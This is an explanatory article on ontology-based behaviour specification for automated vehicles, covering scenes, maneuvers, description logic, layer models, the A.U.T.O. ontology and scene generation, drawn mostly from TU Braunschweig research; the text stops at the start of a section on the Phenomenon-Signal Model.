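# Ontology-based behaviour specification for automated vehicles: scenes, maneuvers and the facts that justify them

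## What does it mean to specify a vehicle's behaviour, and what is an ontology?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can carry out the whole task of driving, at least on some roads and under some conditions, with no person steering it or watching the traffic. Its engineers have to write a behaviour specification beforehand, which sets out how the vehicle should behave, such as where it stops, whom it lets pass and when it may change lanes. They can write this in ordinary prose, but a group at Technische Universität Braunschweig in Germany has proposed also using ontologies. In computer science, an ontology is a formal definition of the kinds of thing in some field and the relations between them, in a language that a program can process. The group's method, the Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis, links each driving action the vehicle may take to the circumstances that justify it and to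 the law or other source from which the developers took the rule.

### A car comes up to a pedestrian crossing

*An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) introduces the task with a car that approaches a pedestrian crossing while someone at the roadside is about to cross. The car should obviously stop, but a developer cannot simply write "the car stops", because a requirement must state the conditions under which it applies. Under German traffic law, stripes on the road and blue signs mark a crossing. The requirement has to mention them because they are why the car must stop there and not fifty metres earlier.

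German law obliges drivers to let pedestrians cross if they recognisably want to use the crossing. Salem, Haber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge*, an earlier German paper on the method, that the traffic regulation gives no direct guidance on what makes such a wish recognisable. The developer must therefore choose something a machine can observe as a proxy for the intention. Closeness to the crossing is an obvious candidate, but it assumes that anyone nearby wants to cross, which is wrong for somebody waiting there for a friend.

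The answer is less certain if the pedestrian is a few metres away from the stripes. Salem and colleagues think it can be reasonable to assume that an adult there will wait for the car to pass. A child might walk out, believing that the crossing gives them priority. The people involved also want different things. A passenger may want the car to stop only when a collision is imminent, while a pedestrian may expect it to slow down early.

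Even if a car had flawless sensors, someone would still have to decide whose expectation counts and what the car should assume about a child.

### Why the developer has to decide

A human driver settles such questions on the spot, but with enough automation nobody in the car does. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the usual scale of automation, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automated driving wherever a human could drive). According to its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), systems at Levels 3 to 5 perform the complete "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, braking, watching the surroundings and deciding from moment to moment what to do.

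At SAE Level 2 and below, the developer has to show that the assistance system and the driver work together safely, and the driver's judgement makes up for much of what the developer overlooked. From Level 3 upwards, the developer has to show that the vehicle itself behaves safely towards the traffic around it. This changes the developer's engineering responsibility, but national law determines who is liable after a crash.

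A vehicle in perfect working order can still hurt someone if its developer got the specification wrong. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard that engineers cite as ISO 21448, includes "insufficiencies of specification" among the causes of hazards, alongside performance insufficiencies in the electronics. If the camera mistakes a child for a post, that is a performance insufficiency. But if the camera detects the child and the car drives on because the software correctly applies a rule that people away from a crosswalk will wait, the fault is an insufficiency of specification, since every component worked and the rule itself was wrong.

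Gaps of this sort are hard to find by testing the car against its requirements, because the requirements contain the mistake. Somebody has to examine the assumptions, which is possible only if the developers wrote them down. This is the main argument for an explicit, formal specification.

### Scenes, scenarios and maneuvers

To specify which action a vehicle should take in which circumstances, developers need a unit of circumstance and a unit of action. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*, in which Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues found the existing definitions vague and sometimes contradictory. In one earlier account, a scene could last several seconds, long enough for a whole overtaking maneuver. Ulbrich and colleagues objected that nobody can say exactly when such a scene ends and the next begins,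 so they defined a scene as a snapshot. It includes the scenery, the dynamic elements (whatever moves or could move), the states and abilities of everyone who acts or observes, and the relations among all these things. The scenery covers everything fixed in place, from lanes to traffic lights, as well as weather and light, which hardly change in an instant.

They add that the description of a scene can be complete only in a simulated world. A car on a real road has a partial and uncertain description, from its own point of view. A developer writing a specification can describe a scene completely, as in a simulation, because the developer decides what is in it, such as a pedestrian standing at the kerb. Salem and colleagues rely on this when they leave sensor uncertainty to the later technical design instead of including it in the specification.

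A scenario is a sequence of scenes that starts from an initial scene, develops through actions and events, and spans a period of time. Ulbrich and colleagues represent all the possible futures of a starting scene as a tree, with scenes as the nodes and actions and events as the branches, so a scenario is one path through the tree. In their example, a car on a two-lane road indicates, changes lane and follows the new lane, and each action results in a new scene. Engineers call the vehicle at the centre of a scenario the ego vehicle. In the tests relevant here, ASAM's *Terms and definitions* defines it as the vehicle controlled by the system being tested.

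In this vocabulary, a situation is narrower than a scene. It includes only what is relevant to one vehicle's choice, given its goals. For example, a cyclist on a separate cycle path beside the road is part of the scene regardless of where the car is going. The cyclist is also part of the situation if the car is about to turn right across the path, but may not be if the car is going straight on and the cyclist has no way of leaving the path.

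A maneuver takes a vehicle from one scene to the next. Salem and colleagues adopt a definition by Jatzkowski and colleagues, in which a maneuver is a logical abstraction of the paths a vehicle might drive, always has an intention behind it, and is only partly observable from outside. For example, stopping at a crossing is one maneuver, however the vehicle brakes. An onlooker who sees a car slow down cannot be sure whether it is yielding to a pedestrian or about to park. When a vehicle could perform more than one maneuver in a scene, each is a maneuver option. Salem and colleagues build these options by pairing a lateral action (keep the lane, change lane, pass) with a longitudinal one (start, stop, follow the desired speed, follow the vehicle ahead). At the crossing, the options include "keep the lane and stop" and "keep the lane and follow the desired speed".

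Salem and colleagues define a behaviour specification as a consistent set of requirements for which maneuver options an automated vehicle may perform under specified conditions. Because it covers what the vehicle may do, the specification need not identify a single correct action, but it should give people criteria for judging several. Consistency rules out requirements that demand both stopping and driving on in the same scene. Behaviour includes the stimulus as well as the response, so "the car stops because somebody wants to use the crossing" is a more complete description than "the car stops".

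### How much detail, and for which roads

So far we have described the crossing only in words. This suits the early phase of a project, when experts from several fields discuss hazards and need natural language, but it is useless later, when a test bench needs exact numbers in a file. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) derive these needs from the development process for safety-critical vehicle electronics. Because no single notation can meet both, they describe the same scenario at three levels of detail, which they call functional, logical and concrete.

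They use one example for all three kinds of scenario. In the functional scenario, a car follows a truck on the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve. The words come from an agreed vocabulary, and replacing "curve" with "straight" gives a different scenario. For the logical scenario, engineers translate every word into parameters with ranges of values. The lanes get a width, the curve gets a radius, and each vehicle gets a position along its lane. "Follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position is greater than the car's. The engineers can add probability distributions, or a correlation between, say, lane width and curve radius. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter. Because the ranges are continuous, a logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, so someone has to choose representative values.

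Only a concrete scenario can be run as a test. Menzel and colleagues note that the tester must also add the vehicle's expected behaviour, without which the test has no pass criterion. The behaviour specification can supply this expected behaviour.

The three levels have come into common use. According to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025), a car manufacturer derived logical scenarios from a UN regulation and used them for an automated lane-keeping system. The same paper calls the term "concrete scenario" confusing and splits it into scenarios that are concrete at the level of trajectories and scenarios that are concrete at the level of attributes. Salem and colleagues avoid that problem by staying on the functional level, arguing that developers need an initial behaviour specification before they design the system. This makes their specification less precise, because a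 word like "near" doesn't give a distance in metres.

The conditions also need an outer boundary, for which there are two distinct terms. The target operational domain is the set of conditions in which people will expect the vehicle to operate. The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which designers built a particular driving system. If the vehicle is to serve a city with foggy winters, for example, fog belongs to the target operational domain whether or not the sensors can cope with it. Fog belongs to the operational design domain only if the system was designed for it, and a developer might well decide to keep the vehicles in the depot on foggy mornings instead.

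A specification that comes before the design can only refer to the target operational domain. Salem and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that even if the specified behaviour is right in every scenario they considered, this does not show that the vehicle can perform it.

The definition of the operational design domain can also cause problems. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, distinguishes functional and logical versions of the domain, as is done for scenarios, and says that misalignment between them is a major source of specification insufficiency. For example, one engineer might write "light rain" in the concept document while another enters a threshold in millimetres per hour. If the document was meant to cover heavier rain than the threshold does, nobody has considered the difference.

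### What the law demands in general, and what the car should do here

Lawmakers write traffic rules in general terms and leave the hard cases to exceptions, courts and common sense. An automated vehicle has to act in a specific situation, so Salem and colleagues use separate terms for what the rules require in general and what the vehicle should do in that situation.

In the 2022 paper, Salem and colleagues define norm behaviour (*Normverhalten*) as the behaviour of a road user that results from legal, social and ethical rules, and from safety mechanisms, across scenarios. Target behaviour (*Sollverhalten*) comes from the same sources, but is the behaviour developers are to implement in a specific scenario. The 2024 paper drops safety mechanisms from the definition and ties both terms to systems engineering. Norm behaviour becomes part of the stakeholder needs, which can be vague and can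 contradict one another. Target behaviour becomes part of the stakeholder requirements, which require someone to have interpreted the vague terms and settled the conflicts.

Their 2022 example is the norm that vehicles do not cross solid lane markings. If something blocks the car's lane and the neighbouring lane is free, a developer could write a rule for this scenario that lets the car cross the line, and could justify it by necessity under section 16 of the *Ordnungswidrigkeitengesetz* (OWiG), the German act on regulatory offences. The target behaviour in this scenario then departs from the norm for a stated reason, while the norm itself stays unchanged.

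The justification may not hold, because it is open to doubt whether a blocked lane amounts to necessity. Salem and colleagues do not argue that it does, and they expect that courts or ethics councils may have to rule on the justification's legitimacy afterwards. The plea is also unusual. A person normally invokes necessity for one act in one emergency, whereas here a developer invokes it in advance for every car in the fleet and every blocked lane that fits the description. Even if the justification fails, the company can show what it decided and why when someone sees one of these cars cross a solid line. Without that record, it would have to work out the reason from the software, which might not be possible.

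### What an ontology contains

Such a record could also be written in prose. The first reason to use something more formal is that people use different words for the same thing and the same word for different things, as Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) stress in *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving*. Their safety example is a company's claim that its software misses acceptably few pedestrians. The claim holds only if everyone who relies on it means by "pedestrian" exactly what the people who labelled the test data meant. Westhofen and colleagues describe an ontology as a formalised version of a shared mental model of some part of the world, which fixes the meanings of such words.

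An ontology is based on description logic, a family of formal languages less expressive than full first-order logic. This restriction means a program can always determine in finite time whether a statement follows from the ontology. Description logic uses three kinds of name. A class, such as Vehicle, stands for a set of things. An individual stands for one particular thing, such as the car in this scene. A relation stands for a set of pairs, such as each vehicle paired with the lane it is on.

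With these names one writes statements of two sorts. Those about classes and relations in general make up the T-Box, short for terminological box. Those about particular individuals make up the A-Box, or assertional box. Formally, an ontology is the pair O = (T, A). Here is a very small one, which extends an example about vehicles, lanes and roads from the 2022 German paper:

```
T-Box (definitions)
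  Car ⊑ Vehicle
  Lane ⊑ ∃partOf.Road
  Vehicle ⊓ Road ⊑ ⊥

A-Box (instances)
  Car(car1)    Lane(lane1)    Road(road1)
  isOn(car1, lane1)
  partOf(lane1, road1)
```

The sign ⊑ means that everything in the class on its left also belongs to the class on its right, so the first line of the T-Box means "every car is a vehicle". The next line means "every lane is part of some road". In the last line, ⊓ stands for what two classes have in common and ⊥ stands for the class with no members, so the line means "nothing is both a vehicle and a road". The A-Box describes one scene, with one car on one lane of one road.

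Engineers write such statements in OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which is based on description logic. Salem and colleagues edited theirs in Protégé, a program with a graphical interface, partly because it helps people understand the machine-readable version.

### What a reasoner derives

A reasoner is a program that takes the T-Box and the A-Box and derives what follows from them. In the example, it derives Vehicle(car1), which nobody had entered. If we add a second lane without naming its road, the reasoner derives that the lane is part of some road, though not which one. If we enter Road(car1), it reports a contradiction, because car1 is already a vehicle and the last line of the T-Box rules out anything being both. Without that line, the reasoner would accept an object that is both a car and a road, because it uses only what the T-Box and A-Box contain.

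Westhofen and colleagues list the standard queries for a reasoner. It can check whether a class can have any members; if it cannot, a definition probably contains a mistake. It can also check whether one class includes another, whether two classes are equivalent, and whether a particular individual belongs to a given class, or find all the individuals that belong to that class.

There is one conclusion that the example does not yield, though any child would draw it: car1 is on road1. The A-Box puts the car on the lane and the lane in the road, and nothing connects the two statements. Salem and colleagues use exactly this inference to show that somebody has to supply a rule, however trivial it looks. In SWRL, the Semantic Web Rule Language, which adds if-then rules to OWL, it could read:

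```
Vehicle(?v) ^ Lane(?l) ^ Road(?r) ^ isOn(?v, ?l) ^ partOf(?l, ?r)
  -> isOn(?v, ?r)
```

Names with a question mark are variables, the caret means "and", and the arrow separates the conditions from the conclusion. The rule holds for every vehicle, lane and road that meet all the conditions, so the reasoner can put in car1, lane1 and road1 and derive isOn(car1, road1). Logicians call a rule of this shape a Horn clause. Conditions may also compare numbers, such as a speed and a limit. Every variable in the conclusion must also appear in the conditions, so a rule can add facts about the things in a scene but cannot introduce new things. OWL itself could express this particular inference as a chain of relations, but somebody would still have to write it down. A behavioural rule has the same shape, with a maneuver option in its conclusion.

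Description logic has no explicit way to represent time, which seems a serious limitation in a language for describing traffic. Salem and colleagues therefore formulate every concept and rule with respect to a single scene. This works because they define a scene as a snapshot, within which nothing changes. A maneuver then leads from one scene to the next.

### Missing information is not a "no"

An OWL reasoner works under the open-world assumption, so it does not treat a statement as false just because it cannot derive it. If an ontology O does not entail α, it need not follow that O entails ¬α. For example, the A-Box mentions no second car on lane1, so the reasoner cannot determine whether there is one. An airline's booking system, by contrast, reports that a passenger has no booking if it has no record of one.

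Westhofen and colleagues explain why the open-world assumption suits road traffic. Suppose someone walks along the road in a carnival costume, and the perception software fails to detect them because of their unusual shape. The A-Box then contains no road user. A system that treated missing entries as false would derive that the road is empty. Under the open-world assumption, the reasoner does not derive this, and a query about people near the road can show that their absence is not established.

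Salem and colleagues compare the open-world assumption to the position of the developer, who can never list every condition that a vehicle will meet. If something is missing from the specification, nobody has considered it, and it would be wrong to treat it as false. They conclude that the assumption does not directly limit their method, since a reasoner can check whether what the developers wrote is consistent, and the development process has to take care of completeness, for example through safety analyses. That is fair, but it leaves the harder half of the job outside the logic. If the developers forget about children, the reasoner will not flag the omission. At best, they will notice that in some scene it derives no maneuver, or one that no sensible person would want.

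The assumption also affects how developers can write exceptions. In OWL and SWRL, adding statements never cancels a conclusion that already followed. Suppose one rule requires the car to stay in its lane wherever there is a solid line, and another requires it to change lanes when an obstacle blocks the way. Both rules apply in a scene with a solid line and an obstacle. If the T-Box states that no vehicle can do both at once, the reasoner reports a contradiction instead of giving one rule priority. The developer has to build the exception into the first rule by adding the condition that the lane is free. The absence of an obstacle from the A-Box does not establish that condition. Somebody has to state that the lane is free, or write a rule that derives it from something else in the scene.

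## How can an ontology describe roads, signs and road users?

The example ontology so far has one car, one lane and one road. An ontology for real traffic needs hundreds of classes, and the people who write it have to agree on where each one belongs. An arrow painted on the asphalt, for instance, could be classed as part of the road or as a kind of traffic sign. The Braunschweig group and many others settle such questions with a layer model, which divides a traffic scene into a few numbered levels, starting with the road and including the weather. According to *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), the six-layer version is the most widely adopted structured model for scenario-based testing.

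### From four layers to six

Schuldt, an engineer at TU Braunschweig, first used layers to generate tests for driver assistance systems. Schuldt's 2017 doctoral thesis described four layers. The first was the base road network, including its markings. The second adapted that network to a particular situation by adding signs, guardrails, buildings, street lamps or roadworks. The third contained road users and their actions, and the fourth contained weather and other environmental conditions.

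*Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer, 2017) separates these parts more strictly so that a program can combine them into scenes automatically. Permanent traffic infrastructure stays on layer 2, while roadworks and other temporary changes move to a new layer 3. The top-level classes in layer 2 are traffic rules, such as a speed limit or a no-passing zone, and their subclasses are the signs and markings that show drivers the rule. Everything that is not infrastructure, whether or not it can move, goes on layer 4, and the environment becomes layer 5.

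Bock and colleagues added a sixth layer in 2018 for digital information, such as map data and radio messages between vehicles. They were working on motorway scenarios in PEGASUS, a German research project on testing highly automated driving. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, found that the layers' names and contents varied between publications. They wrote a single reference definition and extended it from motorways to cities. The table shows the layer to which some common things belong in each version.

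| | Four layers (Schuldt) | Five layers (2017) | Six layers (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course of the road | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lane markings | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Guardrails | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Buildings | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Roadworks | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Vehicles and pedestrians | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Weather | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Radio messages, current colour of a traffic light | – | – | 6 |

In the table's five-layer column, buildings are on layer 4 only because they are not infrastructure. Bagschik and colleagues were modelling motorways and had little reason to discuss them. They write that the first layer includes road markings, but they put the solid and dashed lines of their own example scene on the second. The table follows Scholtes and colleagues, who read the paper as placing markings on layer 2.

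Such differences are harmless within one project. But Scholtes and colleagues expect manufacturers and suppliers to exchange individual layers, and a supplier who received only layer 1 of a five-layer description would not get the stop lines.

### What can change during a scenario

The 2020 version divides the layers mainly by time. Everything on layers 1 to 3 stays the same for the whole scenario, while anything on layers 4 to 6 may change. For example, a tree belongs on layer 2 while it stands at the roadside, on layer 4 while it is falling, and on layer 3, as a temporary modification, once it lies across the road. A lane marking under snow goes on layer 3 if the snow is there throughout and on layer 4 if the snow gradually covers it.

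An object and its properties can be on different layers. A traffic light is on layer 1 because its position is fixed, but its current colour is on layer 6 because a controller sends the colour as digital information.

How long "temporary" may last is less clear. Bagschik and colleagues set the limit at one day without much explanation. Scholtes and colleagues looked for a better figure in German regulations and found several. The roadworks guidelines classify anything over a day as long-lasting, a handbook has a category for temporary markings that stay for more than 180 days, and a temporary building needs a special permit after three months in one place. Scholtes and colleagues recommend judging each case by the purpose of the description instead of using a fixed threshold. This is reasonable advice for one engineer, but two engineers who follow it can still assign the same building site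 to different layers.

The split between fixed and changing things also matches the file formats that driving simulators use. In *From Functional to Logical Scenarios*, Menzel, Bagschik and colleagues (2019) turned motorway scenarios written in keywords into simulator files. They put the first three layers into OpenDRIVE, a format for roads, and layers 4 and 5 into OpenSCENARIO, a format for traffic and weather.

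Scholtes and colleagues want the description to be the same for every observer. They therefore exclude the friction coefficient, which depends on the tyre as well as on the asphalt and the rain. They also exclude occlusion, because a parked van can hide a child from one driver but not from another. An engineer can calculate both later from what the layers contain.

More important for a behaviour specification, they exclude goals, values and norms. Their description of the pedestrian crossing would contain the stripes, the blue signs, the pedestrian and the car, but not the driver's duty to stop. They do assume that signs and markings have the meanings given in the German traffic regulation and the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals. But no duty follows from the description alone, so a developer has to represent duties somewhere else.

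Researchers who don't use ontologies have also adopted the layers. In *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation*, Hubert, Elghazaly and Frank (2025) dropped the digital layer because it is invisible in video. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro describe recorded street scenes layer by layer, then told a language model to make each scene unusual by editing only one layer. They could then measure the change within that layer by counting the objects of each type before and after the edit. According to *RoadGen* (2024), most research on generating scenarios varies only vehicles, pedestrians and weather (layers 4 and 5) and pays little attention to the road and signs on the lower layers.

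### One lane at three levels of detail

The layers only sort things into groups, so an ontology has to add the classes and relations. Salem and colleagues define these in their "operational domain ontology", which describes the conditions in which the vehicle will drive, while a second ontology contains the behaviour. They use the five-layer model without the later changes by Scholtes and colleagues. They therefore put the stripes of a pedestrian crossing (sign 293 in German law) and the blue sign beside it (sign 350) on layer 2, whereas the newer model would put both on layer 1.

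At the top of the operational domain ontology are four classes, shown here with some of the things they include:

```
Chronological Entity   Scenario, Scene
Scene Entity           Lane (layer 1), Lane Change (layer 4)
Characteristic         Lane Width Geometry
                         - Constant Lane Width
                         - Linear Lane Width
Parameter              Start Width, End Width
```

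Chronological entities order the description in time. Scene entities are anything that can be present in a scene, including maneuvers such as a lane change. A scene entity has only the features that all members of its class share. Features that vary between members become characteristics, which describe the entity in words, and parameters give the characteristics numerical values.

Suppose a lane narrows ahead of some roadworks. In a functional scenario, which uses only words, the developer gives the lane the characteristic Linear Lane Width, meaning that its width changes at a constant rate. For a logical scenario, the developer adds the two parameters with ranges, say a start width of 3.50 to 3.75 metres and an end width of 2.75 to 3.25 metres. For a concrete scenario, a tester picks one value from each range. If the lane is L metres long, its width at a distance s from the start is

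```
w(s) = w_start + (w_end - w_start) · s / L
```

The lane is 100 metres long and narrows from 3.75 metres at the start to 3.25 metres at the end, so it is 3.50 metres wide at the halfway point. It is the same lane in the same ontology at all three levels, so nobody has to describe it again in another notation, and a tester who wonders why it narrows can check the original wording.

The ranges for the two ends of a lane should not overlap. If they did, a tester could pick the same value for both and get a lane of constant width, which doesn't fit the term "linear lane width" in any useful sense. Menzel and colleagues note that successive lanes in an OpenDRIVE file must also match in width, so the end width of one lane fixes the start width of the next. Maneuvers add further constraints, since a vehicle that "approaches" another must be the faster of the two. Menzel and colleagues store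 the constraints in a separate file so that whoever generates the test cases can choose valid combinations of values.

Salem and colleagues included the parameters for later use, since their own specification stays at the functional level.

### The Automotive Urban Traffic Ontology

Westhofen and colleagues built a larger ontology, the Automotive Urban Traffic Ontology (A.U.T.O.), on the six-layer model. They wanted a reasoner to find "criticality phenomena" in traffic recordings, which are circumstances associated with increased danger, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a van. They published A.U.T.O. as open source, in 26 OWL 2 files.

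Each layer has a core and an implementation. The core contains the general classes that other parts of the ontology refer to, such as Lane, and the implementation contains specialised classes, which might include bus lanes or cycle lanes. Someone writing a rule about lanes in general can use the core without knowing which kinds of lane the implementation defines.

Some concepts don't belong to any layer. Two cars have a distance between them, and so do a car and a building. A.U.T.O. therefore has separate modules for time, geometry and physics, as well as for activities, communication and perception. The physics module includes these two statements:

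```
Dynamical_Object ⊑ Spatial_Object
Non_Moving_Dynamical_Object ≡ Dynamical_Object ⊓ ∃has_velocity.{0.0}
```

The sign ≡ means that the classes on either side have exactly the same members. If the A-Box contains a car with a velocity of zero, the reasoner puts it in the class of dynamical objects that are not moving, so nobody has to label it as stationary. The perception module covers occlusion, which Scholtes and colleagues kept out of the layers because it depends on the observer.

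A.U.T.O. also deals with time differently from the ontology of Salem and colleagues, who write every rule for a single scene. A.U.T.O. represents a cyclist who appears in two successive scenes as two individuals linked by the relation identical_to, so a rule can cover both scenes. For example, one rule finds cyclists who are on the pavement in one scene and ride over a pedestrian crossing in the next, in front of a car whose path they cross.

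The criticality phenomena determine how finely the ontology divides things up, for example whether it distinguishes a bicycle from an electric scooter, so that each distinction has a reason connected with safety. The rule about the cyclist required a class Bicyclist, defined as a human who rides a bicycle. "Rides" was defined as being mounted on something, and "mounted" was left undefined because it was judged to be clear enough and observable in the data. A reviewer can check which phenomenon requires each class, and a class that none requires probably doesn't need to be there. But if the list of phenomena has a gap, the ontology will have the same gap.

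Builders of ontologies often start from an upper-level ontology, which defines very general categories, such as object, process and quality, so that ontologies from different fields can be combined. Westhofen and colleagues decided against this because they could not find one that was suitable for their reasoner, well documented, implemented, easy to understand and modular. Instead they imported two smaller, widely used ontologies, GeoSPARQL for geometry and OWL Time for time. They mention that ASAM, the standards body behind OpenDRIVE and OpenSCENARIO, was working on the harder option of connecting a traffic ontology to an upper-level one.

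Their choice seems sensible for a tool with one purpose, and an upper-level ontology would not have settled the finer disagreements. A.U.T.O. formally defines a pedestrian crossing as something with a rectangular area to which sign 350, the blue sign, applies, although its written definition mentions white stripes. Salem and colleagues require both the stripes and the blue sign for a valid crossing. If the street has been resurfaced and the stripes haven't been repainted yet, the place is still a pedestrian crossing under A.U.T.O.'s formal definition but not under Salem and colleagues' definition.

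### Questions the ontology should answer

Designers can test an ontology with competency questions, which they write before building it and which a reasoner should be able to answer using it. Westhofen and colleagues derived seven such questions from the stages of developing and approving an automated vehicle. Four concern particular scenarios, which are described in the A-Box, and three the definitions in the T-Box.

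One of the A-Box questions is whether a given scenario belongs to a certain class of scenarios, and their example is "Does the scenario have an occluded pedestrian?" If s1 is the scenario, the reasoner has to establish

```
(∃has_traffic_entity.Occluded_Pedestrian)(s1)
```

which means that at least one of the things in s1 is an occluded pedestrian. A test engineer can use the answer to search recordings for suitable test cases, or to check that a simulation contained the danger it was supposed to contain. The reasoner cannot do the trigonometry needed to work out who can see whom. A separate Python program does this first and enters the occlusions in the A-Box. (How well this works on recorded traffic is a matter for the later discussion of scale and errors.)

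An example of a T-Box question is whether a foggy night and sun glare can occur together. Formally, the reasoner checks whether the two classes of scenario have no members in common:

```
Foggy_Night_Scenario ⊓ Sun_Glare_Scenario ⊑ ⊥
```

If the T-Box implies that the combination is impossible, the safety engineers can ignore it and estimate the two risks separately. This requires the T-Box to include the facts that sun glare requires daylight and that it cannot be day and night at once. Otherwise, the reasoner will not rule the combination out, and the engineers will spend time on something that can't happen. A wrong statement that excludes a combination that does occur would be more dangerous than a missing one.

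Westhofen and colleagues designed A.U.T.O. for all seven questions but tested it only on the three about membership. They left out the useful task of producing a concrete example of a given class of scenarios because it would have required a different architecture. Work that uses ontologies to create scenes addresses that task.

### Creating motorway scenes from an ontology

In an earlier project to develop an unmanned vehicle that protects road workers on the hard shoulder, Bagschik and colleagues generated scenes for the hazard analysis by combining entries from a database. Many of the scenes were physically impossible or made no sense. The database did not record what its entries meant, so the developers had to code this knowledge into the program as exceptions, which were hard to review. The group therefore moved this knowledge into an ontology of German motorways with 284 classes, 762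 logical axioms and 75 rules. Much of the content came from the official guidelines for building motorways. Experts added what the guidelines leave out, for instance that speed limits for individual lanes require at least three lanes in each direction.

The program starts with the road. The ontology lists the mandatory and optional elements of every standard layout. The RQ 31 layout, for example, must have two lanes and a hard shoulder, and may have barriers, embankments and traffic rules such as a speed limit. A Java program reads these lists and builds every valid combination, each in its own A-Box. An A-Box for RQ 31 then contains two lanes and a hard shoulder, but not yet their relative positions.

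The reasoner next derives which elements are to the left or right of each other, and which are in front or behind, but only for direct neighbours. The paper describes left and right as inverse relations, so if lane A is to the left of lane B, then lane B is to the right of lane A. However, it calls them "reflexive", which would mean that everything has the relation to itself. This looks like a slip of wording, since the generated scenes have the correct arrangement. But a developer who declared the relations reflexive in OWL would make the reasoner derive that every lane is to the left and right of itself.

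The program then skips layer 3, which had not been implemented, and adds traffic. Each lane has a fixed number of positions, and the program places the vehicles in these positions in every possible way. It then removes duplicates, such as scenes that differ only because two cars have swapped places. Swapping a car and a truck does produce a new scene.

Once every vehicle has a place, the reasoner derives which maneuvers each could perform, using one rule per maneuver. For example, a car can change to the left if it has a lane on its left and no vehicle occupies the positions beside it and in front of it in that lane. As described, the rule has no condition for vehicles approaching from behind.

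The last step before varying the weather is to apply further rules that remove invalid or forbidden combinations. If layer 2 contains an overtaking ban for trucks, these rules remove the scenes in which a truck overtakes. Scenes in which two cars are about to move into the same gap are invalid in a catalogue of normal driving, but they would be kept in a search for dangerous scenes.

For a single layout of a three-lane motorway in good weather, with three vehicles and three positions per lane, this produced 1,016 distinct scenes. With duplicates, there would have been more than three times as many. If all three vehicles are cars, there are only 84 ways to place them on the nine positions, so most of the variety must come from the maneuvers. In a separate run, the authors generated 652 different setups of roads and traffic rules for motorways with two, three and four lanes, without vehicles.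 If each setup gave as many scenes as the one they filled with traffic, the total would be about 660,000, not counting scenes with roadworks or rain.

The catalogue contains too many scenes for anyone to read, but the authors argue that an engineer can check the ontology instead, because correct knowledge will lead to correct scenes. This holds for errors that are visible in the ontology, but it is less convincing for what the method cannot represent. For example, a vehicle occupies one position however long it is, so the catalogue has no scene in which two motorcycles ride beside one truck. A reviewer who reads the rules one by one could easily miss this, since each rule may be correct. The authors acknowledge the problem with vehicle dimensions, and add that some real motorways don't follow the guidelines. They recommend using their method together with recorded traffic.

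### Changing a recorded scene

One can also create a new scene by slightly changing a recorded one. *Contextual Reasoning for Scene Generation* (Bozzato, Eiter and colleagues, 2023) does this to obtain examples on which a neural network is likely to fail. Each new scene must be realistic (consistent with the ontology), interesting (containing a particular difficulty) and as similar as possible to the original.

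Bozzato and colleagues use a logic that, unlike OWL, allows exceptions to a general statement. They divide knowledge into contexts, some more specific than others, and let a specific context override a default from a more general one. In their example, dogs are not dangerous animals by default, but they are in a more specific context. The general statement stays unchanged, but the reasoner doesn't apply it to dogs in that context.

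In the prototype, each of five contexts represents one kind of difficulty, such as a road sign together with smoke, or a rolling container with no people in the scene. Suppose the recorded scene contains two children, a car and one other object, and the chosen difficulty is the container. In the ontology, every child is a human, so neither child can remain in the class Child. The solver removes both from that class and makes the other object a rolling container. Each change adds one point, for a total of three. The solver accepts the new scene because no set of changes with a lower total meets the conditions.

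Speed depended on how the authors translated the problem for the solver. Their general translation, with all five contexts, was already slow for scenes of ten objects. A version specialised for this task took about 0.67 seconds for a scene with more than 300 objects.

The prototype can only add objects to classes or remove them from classes. It doesn't move anything, so "realistic" means only that a scene has no logical contradictions, and the container could still be in an odd place. The authors had not yet turned the descriptions into images or tested whether training on them improves a network.

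### Possible maneuvers and lawful ones

These descriptions do not specify behaviour. Salem and colleagues point out that scene creation like that of Bagschik and colleagues yields some ego-vehicle maneuvers that are logically possible but would deliberately break traffic rules. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* similarly states that ontology-based scene generation does not determine which behaviour to test.

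The motorway ontology removes some forbidden maneuvers, such as a truck overtaking where there is a ban, but only where somebody has written a rule. The finished catalogue doesn't record what was removed or which law was the reason. Removing these maneuvers for vehicles other than the ego vehicle may also be a mistake, because truck drivers sometimes ignore overtaking bans and an automated car has to cope with them. The developer needs to know what other road users might do, legal or not, and what the ego vehicle is allowed to do given both the law and which positions are free.

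One response is to restrict the generator with formal rules taken from legal sources. Da Costa and colleagues proposed this, as Salem and colleagues report, and concluded that interpreting those sources needs its own formal method.

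## How does the model get from a scene to the permitted maneuvers?

Salem and colleagues use if-then rules to derive the ego vehicle's maneuver options. The conditions of these rules are facts, such as "somebody wants to use the crossing". A camera cannot measure what somebody wants, so the developer also has to specify how the vehicle derives facts from its measurements. The idea of facts and rules comes from an earlier model that Salem worked on with engineers from Bosch, PROSTEP and two Fraunhofer institutes.

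### From a measurement to a fact

In *Phenomenon-Signal Model*, Beck, Salem and colleagues (2022) ask which signals an automated vehicle must receive, decode or send to drive safely and lawfully. They had city intersections in mind, where too many situations are possible for a plain list of required functions to be enough.

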